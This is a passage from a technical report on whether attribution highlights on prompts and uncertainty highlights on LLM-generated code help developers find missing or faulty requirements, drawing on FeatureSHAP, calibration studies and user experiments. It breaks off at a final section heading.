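Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that the meaning of a generative model's attribution scores depends on which output someone wants to explain, which number measures it, what stays fixed, how the model generates text and which parts of the input may receive credit. The last choice matters because a model's own earlier tokens become part of its input. When a model translates "The dog is black" into French, the words "Le chien est" help it predict "noir"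 and can receive most of the credit, even though the meaning of "noir" comes from "black" in the prompt.

Nguyen uses the term **self-attribution fallacy** for treating credit given to the model's own earlier tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. Nguyen measured this credit on 120 factual questions with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each token as the input changes from blank to real. The model's earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the credit and the question received 25 per cent, with the rest going to the general instructions and formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the earlier answer tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed on average. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so these percentages may be quite different for code.

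Developers can easily underestimate the prompt's influence when a tool explains generated code one token at a time. Suppose a rule in the prompt leads a model to write a check for n greater than m, followed by "return". A tool that explains the next token, the minus sign of −1, may attribute it mostly to the check. A developer might then conclude that the rule hardly mattered, although the model wrote the check because of it. CodeQ's output allows this mistake because its rationales can include code that the model has already written. FeatureSHAP avoids it by scoring only the prompt.

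FeatureSHAP's scores do depend on whether the model writes the code again or the original code is kept and its probability recalculated. Nguyen says that a test of how the prompt influenced a finished text should keep that text and recalculate its probability, because generating a new text tests something else. Regeneration shows what the model would have written without a phrase. One changed token near the start can change the rest of the program, so a phrase may get a high score for changes that have little to do with its meaning.

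Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the original response. For each prompt token they calculate

A = log [ P(response | whole prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The method treats a token as unknown by averaging over all the tokens that could stand in its place, weighted by how likely each one is there. A token's score is positive if the token made the response more probable and negative if it made the response less probable.

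Applying the same idea to whole segments might help find omissions through negative scores. The faulty rounded_avg, which lacks the −1 branch, should be less probable when the prompt contains the −1 rule than when it doesn't. The rule would then get a negative score, suggesting that the code conflicts with the requirement. FeatureSHAP would probably give the rule a score near zero, because the model writes much the same code with or without it, and FeatureSHAP scores can't be negative. This prediction is based only on the formula and would need to be confirmed by experiment. The calculation also needs the model's token probabilities, which are available when the model runs on the user's own computer but often not through a commercial service.

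Small technical choices can change how prompt tokens are ranked. Nguyen applied the same method to three numbers for the same predicted token: its probability, the logarithm of that probability, and the raw score from which the model calculates the probability. The resulting rankings had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings. A developer who sees only the colours can't tell which number a tool used.

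*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), as Nguyen summarises it, proves that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing on certain tasks, such as detecting that a model relies on an irrelevant feature. The proof covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the total change in the output, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Exact Shapley values have both properties. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but some Shapley-based highlights may still be useful. The formula's mathematical appeal therefore can't replace a test on the task for which the developer wants to use the scores.

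Deleting one segment at a time isn't generally a complete method, since the drops in the first invented example add up to 1.2, not 1. The proof therefore doesn't apply to it, though this alone doesn't make it reliable. Its advantage is that each unscaled drop measures how much the code changed when one phrase was deleted. A developer deciding whether to cut a phrase from the prompt may find that more useful than an average over prompts nobody would write, such as one that asks only for rounding.

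### The cost, and what it means for coding agents

Eight segments have 256 combinations, so an exact calculation can take up to 256 generations, plus a CodeBLEU comparison for each shortened prompt. Deleting one segment at a time takes nine generations, including the original. The gap widens quickly, since 20 segments have more than a million combinations. If a prompt is split into 200 single tokens, an exact calculation is impossible in practice, and even deleting one token at a time takes 200 extra generations.

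A compromise is to sample some combinations of segments in addition to the single deletions. When Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared TokenSHAP's estimates with true Shapley values, adding a few combinations made the estimates noisier without improving accuracy much. The estimates became better than those from single deletions only at sampling ratios of about 0.4 and above, which would mean roughly a hundred generations for eight segments.

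Vitale and colleagues report in the August 2026 ACM journal version of their paper that FeatureSHAP can produce an explanation within a few seconds, with much less computation than methods that score single tokens. A few seconds is fast enough for a developer who has asked for one function.

Deleting parts of the prompt to explain the output is much harder with a coding agent, which reads files, edits them and runs tests over many steps. Suppose an agent takes an hour to finish a task and the developer's instructions have eight segments. Deleting one segment at a time would require eight more hours of computing, and trying every combination would require more than ten days. Running the copies in parallel would be faster but cost just as much. Two runs with identical instructions may also differ, because opening a different file early on can lead the agent to a different design. A tool would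 therefore have to repeat each run several times to isolate the effect of a phrase. With five runs per shortened prompt, deleting one segment at a time would take 40 hours of computing.

The comparison is also less clear when an agent writes the code. Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on single functions, where there are only two pieces of code to compare. An agent may change several files, and someone has to decide which changes belong together before CodeBLEU can measure similarity.

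A tool could avoid regeneration by analysing the record of the original run, but the prompt can influence the code indirectly, through text the agent wrote earlier. For example, an agent might copy the −1 rule into a plan and later write the branch from the plan. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that common methods count only the prompt's direct influence on each piece of output and discard any influence that passes through earlier output. Their method, CAGE, records how much each piece depends on everything before it and then traces these links back to the prompt.

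Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of the influence on the branch comes directly from the rule and 80 per cent from the plan, and that 90 per cent of the influence on the plan comes from the rule. A score that counts only direct influence would give the rule 0.2. Adding the route through the plan gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.92. Walker and Ewetz report average gains of up to 40 per cent in faithfulness over methods that ignore such routes. They tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multi-step reasoning tasks, which are much shorter than an hour of an agent's work.

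CAGE treats influence as additive along these routes, which Walker and Ewetz describe as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation. They also set negative influences to zero, because carrying them through many steps makes the totals unstable. This could hide omissions from a developer looking for them, since a requirement that the agent failed to implement may appear as a negative influence on the code it wrote.

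## Whether a highlighted requirement has been implemented correctly

Even a perfectly faithful attribution score does not show whether the code meets the requirement. FeatureSHAP deletes the requirement from the prompt and has the model write the code again, but it never checks the code against the requirement. If the model wrote 1 instead of −1 in every version of rounded_avg, the similarities between the versions, and therefore the scores, would hardly change, but the function would no longer meet the requirement.

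Vitale and colleagues accept this limit and ran no tests. That is reasonable for their purpose, since someone debugging a prompt needs to know what shaped an incorrect program at least as much as a correct one. The limit becomes a problem when a developer uses the highlights to decide whether to accept the code.

### Four outcomes for one rule

Suppose a tool deletes the −1 rule from the rounded_avg prompt and has the model write the function again. Comparing the two programs shows whether the rule had any influence. Calling the original program with 7 and 5 shows whether it obeys the rule for those inputs. All four combinations of results are possible.

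| Outcome | Code written with the rule | Code written without it | rounded_avg(7, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential and right | `if n > m: return -1` | no branch | −1 |
| Influential but wrong | `if n > m: return 1` | no branch | 1 |
| No influence, yet implemented | `if n > m: return -1` | the same branch | −1 |
| No influence and missing | no branch | no branch | "0b0" |

A developer who assumes that a highlighted rule has been implemented correctly would be right about the program that returns −1 because of the rule, but wrong about the one that returns 1. In both programs, deleting the rule removes one short branch, so the similarity falls by about the same amount and the rule gets the same shade of green.

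Some wrong branches would pass the usual check. If the model wrote `n >= m` instead of `n > m`, `rounded_avg(7, 5)` would still correctly return −1, but `rounded_avg(5, 5)` would also return −1 instead of "0b101".

A model can also write the branch without the rule. Another part of the prompt may imply the rule, or the problem may have been in its training data, since HumanEval is public. The model is less likely to do this for an arbitrary convention, such as returning −1, than for a common one, such as returning an empty list when the input is empty. When it does, deleting the rule doesn't change the code, so the rule scores zero. The rule also scores zero for the faulty program from the start of this report, which lacks the branch with or without the rule.

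These last two outcomes match the two explanations Vitale and colleagues give for a near-zero score: the model ignored the requirement, or it met the requirement anyway. They also recommend cutting phrases with little influence to make prompts shorter and cheaper.

That advice is risky if the developer doesn't know which situation applies. If the model ignored the −1 rule, cutting the rule from the prompt removes the only written statement of what the function should do. If the prompt states the rule twice, both statements may score zero, as in the earlier example, and cutting both would lose the branch.

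The developer has to look for the branch or call the function to tell the two situations apart. The same check distinguishes the program that returns −1 from the one that returns 1. After this check, the colour gives no further information about whether the rule holds, although it may have prompted the check.

### What a score could add

Scores could still be useful if low ones fell on missing requirements more often than on implemented ones. Nobody has measured how often they do, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose that models omit 10 per cent of requirements, and that low scores fall on 60 per cent of the missing requirements and 20 per cent of the implemented ones. Here "implemented" means only that the code does something about the requirement, rightly or wrongly. Among 1,000 requirements, the numbers would be:

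| | Low score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Implemented | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The chance that a low-scoring requirement is missing is

P(missing | low) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

For a high-scoring requirement it is 40 out of 760, or 5.3 per cent.

At these rates, highlights would be a good guide to what to check first. A developer who checked only the 240 low-scoring requirements would find 60 of the 100 omissions, compared with about 24 if they checked 240 requirements at random. They would find nothing missing for three out of four of those low-scoring requirements, but each check might take only a few seconds.

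The highlights would be a poor reason to stop checking, because the other 40 omissions have high scores. A requirement can influence the code without being implemented. For example, the rule to return −1 when n is greater than m might instead lead the model to swap the two numbers, so that the call with 7 and 5 returns "0b110", the average of 5, 6 and 7. Deleting the rule would remove the swap, so the rule would get some highlighting even though no line returns −1.

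The risk also adds up over a whole prompt. Suppose a prompt has eight requirements and all of them score high. If omissions are independent of each other, the chance that at least one requirement is missing is

1 − (1 − 40/760)⁸ = 35%

Without any highlights, the chance that a program lacks something the prompt asked for would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. A fully highlighted prompt should therefore make the developer more confident, but more than a third of such programs would still be missing something.

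Omissions are probably not independent. *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a study of how poorly worded requirements affect code, tested each requirement separately in small games written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In a dice game, the models sometimes only partly implemented related rules for scoring and ending the game, which belonged in the same function. If omissions cluster like this, they affect fewer programs, with more omissions in each. In the extreme case, where all eight requirements are missing together or not at all, the 35 per cent would fall to 5.3 per cent.

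Code that is present but wrong raises the risk. If a tenth of the implemented requirements are wrong, whatever their score, then 72 of the 720 high-scoring ones are wrong. Another 40 high-scoring requirements are missing, so 112 of the 760 have a fault. The chance that at least one of eight high-scoring requirements is missing or wrong rises to 72 per cent, again assuming independence.

When a better model omits fewer requirements, a low score becomes weaker evidence of an omission, even if the scoring method works just as well. If only 2 per cent of requirements were missing, a requirement with a low score would have a 5.8 per cent chance of being missing, so about 16 of every 17 warnings would be false alarms. Developers might then stop looking at the warnings.

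### Evidence from what models focus on

Most researchers have studied the related question of whether models write better code when they focus on the words people consider important. These researchers often call attribution scores "attention", whichever method produced them.

In *Is Model Attention Aligned with Human Attention?*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two experienced programmers mark the important words in all 164 HumanEval problems. The researchers compared these words with the ones that mattered most to five code models, as scored by twelve different methods. Agreement was low throughout. Even with the methods that agreed best with the programmers, which measure the effect of changing the prompt, a model's top twenty words included fewer than half of the marked words.

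The more accurate models didn't agree with the programmers significantly more than the others (p = 0.553 and p = 0.866 with two ways of computing the scores). This is weak evidence that agreement doesn't matter, because with only five models, the rankings by accuracy and by agreement would have had to match almost perfectly to be significant. Comparing whole models also can't show whether a score helps predict if one requirement in one program was implemented correctly.

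Kou and colleagues then examined 20 incorrect programs generated by CodeGen, the most accurate of the five models. Fourteen lacked a condition, operation or other behaviour specified in the description. Three contained unrelated extra code, and three repeated code needlessly. One of the fourteen just returned an empty list, and the five highest-scoring words included none of the important ones, such as "return a list of words". A developer would have noticed the problem from the highlights, but also from a glance at the code.

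An expanded version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), added GPT-4 and covered 1,138 tasks. To explain errors, the researchers replaced each prompt token with a plausible substitute, had the model regenerate the code and measured how much the text of the code changed. FeatureSHAP's method is similar, but it deletes phrases instead of replacing single tokens.

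Researchers analysed 211 incorrect programs by CodeGen and GPT-4 and judged that attention could explain the error in 57 of them, or 27 per cent. In 32 of the 57, the model had given little weight to the words that described what it got wrong. One task asked for a function that matches an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. The words "followed by zero or more" were not among those with the highest attention scores, and the code required at least one "b".

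In the other 25 programs, the model gave weight to the right words but implemented them incorrectly. One prompt asked for the nth Bell number, the number of ways to divide n objects into groups. The word "bell" was among the most influential, but CodeGen wrote a function for the factorial, the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The two are equal when n is 1 or 2, so tests with those values would pass. When n is 3, the Bell number is 5 and the factorial is 6. A prompt highlight would have coloured "bell" without revealing the error.

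Even among the errors that attention seemed to explain, 44 per cent involved words that a highlight would have marked as influential. The researchers analysed only incorrect programs, so they couldn't test the explanations for the other 56 per cent by checking how often correct programs also came from prompts in which important words had low scores. This must have happened often with GPT-4, which solved 67 per cent of the tasks even though its ten highest-scoring words missed more than a third of the words that programmers had marked. CodeGen missed slightly fewer of the marked words but solved 24 per cent of the tasks.

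Attention explained a much smaller share of GPT-4's errors (3 out of 39) than of CodeGen's (54 out of 172). Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may interpret prompts differently. Current models are much stronger than either of these, so the overall figure of 27 per cent is probably not a good estimate for today's tools.

Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, measured human focus more directly, using eye-tracking data from 27 programmers who read Java methods and wrote summaries of them. Six language models summarised 68 of the same methods, and the researchers used SHAP, a technique based on Shapley values, to score how much each part of the code influenced each summary. No pairing of a model with a measure of human focus showed a significant correlation for more than 22 per cent of the methods, and some of those correlations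 were negative. The models agreed with each other much more than with the programmers.

An expert also rated the summaries. Those from models whose focus was closer to the programmers' were not significantly more accurate (correlation −0.13, p = 0.39) or more complete (0.13, p = 0.38). However, the researchers included only methods on which human and model focus were significantly correlated. The p-values imply that this left about 48 of a possible 408 combinations of method and model, too few to detect a modest relationship. The models were also summarizing code, which is the reverse of generating it. The result doesn't support the idea that a sensible-looking highlight indicates a good output, but it doesn't refute it either.

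### Recent studies and the missing measurement

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared attribution scores for the requirements in a prompt with test results for the same requirements. *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?* (Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers had three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, repair 319 real bugs in Python and Java. Each model received the faulty function and a bug report divided into up to six sections, such as the description, the steps to reproduce the bug and the software versions. The researchers scored the sections with Shapley values and CodeBLEU, much as FeatureSHAP scores phrases.

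Successful repairs tended to rely on several useful parts of the report, such as the description, the error trace and the test code. Failed repairs more often relied heavily on version information. Repairs were also more likely to succeed when the model relied on the parts developers considered important. These results are the strongest support so far for the view that highlights carry information about correctness, and they lend some support to the developer who is reassured when highlights cover the whole prompt.

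The support is limited because Ehsani and colleagues compared the scores with whether the whole repair succeeded. A repair can draw on every section of a report and still miss one edge case. The quality of the bug reports may also explain part of the pattern, since a clear description, an error trace and a test give a model more to draw on and make the bug easier to fix. Ehsani and colleagues call misallocated attention "a key factor" in failed repairs, but an association can't establish that. A stronger test would be to direct the model's attention to the neglected parts of the report and check whether more repairs succeed.

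*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can produce code of similar quality while depending on different words. Shi and colleagues trained models to turn building regulations into Python scripts, then removed one word of a regulation at a time and measured how much less probable the script became. Quality levelled off in models with between 7 and 22 billion parameters, but the word scores of a 7-billion and a 22-billion model had an average similarity of only 0.21, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The comparison covered only 15 regulations. Shi and colleagues also judged quality by similarity to a reference script and ran no tests, so it is unknown which scripts applied the regulations correctly.

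*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that some kinds of attribution can predict correctness. The method traces how features inside the model (patterns in its internal activations) influence each other as it writes a line of code, and represents these influences as a network. A classifier trained on labelled examples then predicts from the network's shape whether the line is correct. It was more accurate than the simpler methods tested, and changing parts of the network could repair some wrong code.

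The work by He and colleagues doesn't carry over to prompt highlights, because they measured influence among the model's internal features, while a highlight shows the influence of phrases in the prompt. Their classifier also learned what correct lines look like from examples labelled by GPT-4o, so it may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. FeatureSHAP doesn't use such labels. Their method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it on a model with only 2 billion parameters. It also classifies the lines that the model wrote, so it has no line to classify when a −1 branch is missing.

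*SWE-Clar* (2026), a study of a different indicator, shows how the missing measurement could be made. It tests whether coding agents can clarify a client's incomplete requirements and then build the software. For each of 512 requirements, it compares the answer to a question about the requirement with the results of tests on the code. The code passed in 86 to 91 per cent of cases when the answer was right, depending on the model, and in 34 to 68 per cent when it was wrong. For 6 to 8 per cent of all requirements, the answer was right but the code failed. The answers therefore helped predict whether the code would pass, but they couldn't replace the tests.

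Researchers could record each requirement's highlight score and whether the code passes the tests for that requirement. They would have to make each highlighted phrase match a single requirement. They should also record whether each failure comes from missing code or incorrect code. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses labels of this kind, assigning each of its 33 hidden tests per task to a type of failure, such as an omitted constraint or a mishandled edge case.

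The researchers would also have to rule out a misleading correlation between low scores and missing requirements. Edge cases take little code, so they get low scores even when the model implements them correctly, as the −1 rule did in the worked example. Models may also omit edge cases more often than core behaviour. Low scores would then coincide with omissions only because both are common among edge cases, and a developer could do just as well by checking every edge case without a tool. To show that highlights add something, the researchers would have to show that the scores distinguish implemented edge cases from missing ones.

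Such a study is feasible for single functions. If models omit 10 per cent of requirements, 250 programs with eight requirements each would contain about 200 omissions, enough to estimate the share of omitted requirements that have low scores to within about 7 percentage points. Scoring requirements by deleting one at a time would take 2,250 generations, and computing exact Shapley values would take 64,000.

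## Highlights on the generated code that mark likely mistakes

Uncertainty highlights mark the generated code itself, whereas with prompt highlights the developer still has to find the relevant code. Researchers can therefore test uncertainty highlights directly by checking whether they fall on real faults and whether programmers who see them submit better code.

### Improbable tokens and edited tokens

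The simplest method is to highlight every token to which the model gave a probability below a set threshold. Vasconcelos and colleagues used 0.694 in their experiment.

The probability of a new variable name often falls below such a threshold. Suppose a model is naming the first variable in rounded_avg, with invented probabilities of 0.45 for "total", 0.25 for "summation", 0.15 for "acc" and 0.15 for everything else. The tool highlights whichever of the three names the model picks, although all three would work. If the model picks "total", that name becomes almost certain wherever the program needs it again, so the tool marks only its first appearance.

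Failing to mark an error is more serious than marking correct code. Suppose the model writes `range(n, m)` instead of `range(n, m + 1)`, and gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.9 because loops in its training data often end that way. The tool marks nothing, even though the function leaves `m` out of the sum.

For the edit-based highlights, Vasconcelos and colleagues marked a token if at least four of six programmers had edited it when they corrected the same completion earlier. This is a best case for the method, because a tool in everyday use would have to predict the edits.

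### Thirty programmers, three tasks

The 30 participants worked for a large technology company in the United States. Half had used Python for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI code-completion tool. Each did three easy tasks from LeetCode, a website of programming problems. Each task started from a faulty completion that Codex had written in 2022. Participants did one task without highlights, one with probability highlights and one with edit highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks and which task came with which highlights. Participants had ten minutes per task and could run unit tests at any time.

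The task in Ugly Number is to check whether a positive integer has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Its completion had the right overall logic but contained syntax that isn't Python. The completion for Base 7, which converts integers to base 7, added an extra 0 to every answer. The completion for Most Common Word, which finds the most frequent permitted word in a paragraph, needed two small repairs.

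Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code, 205 characters for the probability highlights and 203 for the edit highlights. In the Base 7 and Most Common Word tasks, the edit highlights marked only the errors. The probability highlights often marked correct code, such as "class", "if" and "return", where the model had many ways to continue, and they marked only one of the three errors in those two tasks.

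| Average result | No highlights | Probability highlights | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Participants who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Participants were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights (p = 0.003). The advantage of edit highlights over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), though participants added significantly fewer characters with edit highlights (p = 0.010). Unit-test accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.145), so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of highlight leads to more correct code.

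The time limit makes these results harder to interpret. It probably hides part of the difference in speed, because more participants without edit highlights would have needed extra time. In Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished early passed all the unit tests, so accuracy on those tasks depended largely on who finished in time. In Ugly Number, participants who finished early without highlights also passed all the tests, but those with probability highlights averaged 33 per cent and those with edit highlights averaged 50 per cent. Only 8 to 11 people did this task in each condition, and fewer finished early, so these differences could be due to chance.

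Edit highlights made participants more likely to change the marked tokens, though they often changed these tokens without highlights too. They left them unchanged 35.3 per cent of the time with edit highlights and 53.5 per cent of the time with no highlights. Probability highlights had little effect. Participants left the tokens they marked unchanged 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent without highlights. One participant saw so many probability highlights that they ignored them as noise.

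The survival rates can also be used to check roughly whether edit highlights discouraged changes elsewhere. With edit highlights, 75.3 per cent of all tokens and 87.1 per cent of unmarked tokens survived, which implies that about 23 per cent of tokens were marked. Without highlights, overall survival was 79.3 per cent. If the same 23 per cent survived at the lower rate of 53.5 per cent, the remaining tokens must have survived about 87 per cent of the time, nearly the same rate as with highlights. The highlights therefore don't seem to have made participants edit unmarked tokens less. But this is little evidence of whether they checked that code, and no evidence of whether they noticed missing code.

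In interviews, participants preferred shading to exact percentages, and they disliked a single score for the whole completion because it didn't help them find errors. Several wanted to know why a token was uncertain. The edit highlights marked the errors in these completions well, but participants rated their usefulness as about neutral on average. One participant explained that a highlight didn't show whether to delete the token, add something or rewrite the whole line.

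### The edge case in Base 7

The only edit highlight in the Base 7 completion was on the extra 0. Deleting it made the function pass every unit test, but the function still mishandled an edge case the tests didn't cover.

A small invented program, written for zero and positive numbers only, shows how this can happen:

```python
def to_base7(num):
    if num == 0:
        return "0"
    return to_base7(num // 7) + str(num % 7)
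```

The function divides by 7 until it reaches zero and joins the remainders together. It turns 10 into "013", but 10 in base 7 is 13. Deleting the 0 between the quotation marks fixes the result for 10, but the function then returns an empty string when the input is 0, so a complete repair also needs a separate rule for 0.

In the experiment, a similar number of participants in each condition passed the tests but left the edge case unhandled:

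| | No highlights | Probability highlights | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who made this mistake | 2 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Their average time before submitting | 7.53 minutes | 9.05 minutes | 6.84 minutes |

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that programmers may be likely to make this mistake with or without highlights. They also say the quicker submissions with edit highlights may suggest overreliance, but they call the analysis exploratory and inconclusive. Their caution is justified because each average covers only two or three people. The participants had also seen their code pass all the unit tests, which could have reassured them as much as the lack of further highlights did.

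### Why missing code stays unmarked

A highlight can't mark a rule that the model never wrote, such as the −1 rule missing from the faulty rounded_avg. One participant noticed this problem in a completion that was "missing a case", but several took unmarked code to be correct.

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, partly address this problem by counting a token as wrong if a repair changes it or inserts code immediately before it. For example, if a repair adds the −1 check at the top of `rounded_avg`, the first token of `total = 0` counts as wrong. A predictor trained on such examples could learn to mark the place where code is missing.

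The developer would still have to realise that the mark refers to the gap above the line, since `total = 0` is correct. The mark's position is also somewhat arbitrary, because the check would work just as well right before the loop or the return statement. Gros and Devanbu's results combine insertions with other edits, so they don't show how often their predictors find missing code.

### How well scores locate faults

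Gros and Devanbu used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a much smaller open model, to write programs for 1,775 problems. When a program failed its tests, two stronger models tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. Gros and Devanbu used the smallest successful repair to label the lines and tokens that needed editing. These labels include few of the stylistic changes that programmers make when they edit code, but they miss any fault that the tests don't catch. The researchers also discarded failed programs they had no repair for, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

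They then tested whether different scores were well calibrated. If a tool gives each of 100 lines a 30 per cent chance of needing an edit, about 30 of them should need one. To measure this, they used a skill score:

skill = 1 − B / [p × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of lines that need editing. B is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a line needs editing and the outcome, which is 1 if the line was edited and 0 if it wasn't. If 20 per cent of lines need editing and a tool gives every line a probability of 20 per cent, B is 0.16 and the skill is zero. Perfect predictions have a skill of 1, and a negative skill means the tool did worse than giving every line the probability p.

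The table shows the skill of four methods for whole lines, before and after rescaling. Rescaling uses labelled examples to correct scores that are generally too high or too low.

| Basis of the score | GPT-4o: raw | GPT-4o: rescaled | Qwen: raw | Qwen: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | −1.18 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among several programs | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
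| The model's own rating of each line | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| A trained probe | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Generation probabilities did worst, and after rescaling they were little better than giving every line the same score. For GPT-4o, a randomly chosen correct line scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong line 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The figure for the probe was 78 per cent.

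A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict errors from a model's internal activations. The probe in the table used activations from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, even for code that GPT-4o had written. A probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters did nearly as well. Developers could therefore check code from a commercial model whose internals they can't see by running a small open model on their own computers.

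The agreement method also works without access to the model's internals. The model writes five more programs for the same prompt, and each token's score is the share of those programs that keep it. These scores don't reveal missing code. If all five programs contained the −1 check but otherwise matched the faulty rounded_avg, every existing token would get a perfect score. A tool could look for code that the other programs add, but Gros and Devanbu's scores don't count these additions.

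The ranking of the methods changed on RepoCod, a collection of tasks from popular software projects. When Gros and Devanbu trained the probes only on the other collections, the probes' skill on GPT-4o's code for RepoCod was at most 0.08 after rescaling, while the agreement method reached 0.19. The skill of the model's own ratings fell from 0.36 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, to 0.03 on RepoCod. A tool that works well on practice problems may therefore be of little use in a real project.

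False alarms are also hard to avoid when most of the code is right. In GPT-4o's programs for HumanEval+, repairs affected about 215 of roughly 9,000 tokens. A highlighting method that marked 5 per cent of the correct tokens would produce about 440 false alarms, twice the number of tokens that needed repair.

### Confident errors and known failures

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) casts further doubt on generation probabilities as a way to mark likely mistakes. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They averaged the probabilities of the least probable tenth of the tokens in each program, the ones a probability highlight would mark. On HumanEval+, this average was lower in wrong programs than in correct ones for every model, but the ranges overlapped heavily. For CodeLlama, the average was 0.651 in wrong programs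 and 0.703 in correct ones.

On BigCodeBench, the difference reversed for two of the models. The least probable tokens in CodeLlama's wrong programs had an average probability of 0.730, compared with 0.602 in its correct programs, so a threshold that marked low probabilities would tend to mark more of the code in the correct programs. None of the 10 per cent of programs in which CodeLlama was most confident passed the tests. CodeLlama solved only 6.5 per cent of these tasks, so the reversal may not apply to stronger models. It does show that a threshold chosen on one set of tasks can fail on another.

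Some evidence supports using generation probabilities to mark likely mistakes. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites a study of code completion in which tokens with high uncertainty were significantly more likely to be wrong. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that confidence scores based on details such as a revision's least probable tokens were better calibrated than scores for the whole sequence.

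These results are compatible with the weak ones above, because uncertain tokens can be wrong more often than others even if most of them are right and many errors lie in tokens the model was sure of. The definition of an error also matters, since completion studies often count a token as correct only if it matches the original code. They would count "summation" as an error where a programmer had written "total". The code revision study used its scores to judge whole revisions, which is easier than finding the faulty line.

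In Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), probes on a model's activations distinguished correct from incorrect programs well. In the best setting, they ranked a correct program above an incorrect one about 90 per cent of the time. Finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder.

Faulty lines were easier to find when Klassert used only programs known to be wrong. In the best setting, the three highest-ranked lines included a faulty one 81 per cent of the time. For comparison, three random lines from a 20-line program would include a particular faulty line 15 per cent of the time. Klassert therefore suggests first checking whether a program is likely to be wrong and then ranking its lines.

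Highlights on likely mistakes could save time when a test fails in a long program. They help less with a missing requirement, because the developer often learns that the program is wrong by testing that requirement. For example, a developer who calls rounded_avg with 7 and 5 and gets "0b0" already knows which rule to look for.

### Marks that come with alternatives

The most encouraging user study since Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment combined highlights with other help. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents a code-completion assistant that marks places where the model could have made a different and important choice. The assistant starts with a score based on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A second model then assesses what each alternative would change. HiLDe lowers the score if the alternatives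 differ only in style, such as in variable names, and raises it if an alternative would affect something like security. Clicking a mark opens a list of alternatives with short explanations.

Eighteen participants, most of them students, did two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same code model and offered up to five complete alternatives. Their code had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 without it, or 31 per cent fewer (p = 0.01). The basic tests would not have revealed this difference, since participants passed them in 70 of 72 cases. Participants took about twice as long to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, 76 seconds instead of 36.

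Participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' interviews saw little use for alternative tokens, because they could fix something like a missing colon faster by hand. HiLDe's alternatives involved choices that many programmers wouldn't know how to make, such as which function to use for protecting passwords. But the HiLDe study doesn't show how much the marks contributed, because HiLDe added marks, alternatives and explanations together.

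Even so, every participant who used HiLDe for one task, which was to open a file only if it was inside a permitted folder, missed the same flaw. They often picked an alternative that stopped a path from moving up out of the folder, but none handled symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that can point to files elsewhere. One participant fixed the whole problem with the ordinary assistant after consulting documentation. As in Base 7, a repair at a marked place can leave a related case unhandled.

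A list of alternatives might still help with some omissions. Suppose the model began rounded_avg with "total" but also gave "if" a reasonable probability. A tool like HiLDe could then mark "total" and show the start of a check for n greater than m. It would not show the check if the model gave it little or no probability.

### The technique in late 2026

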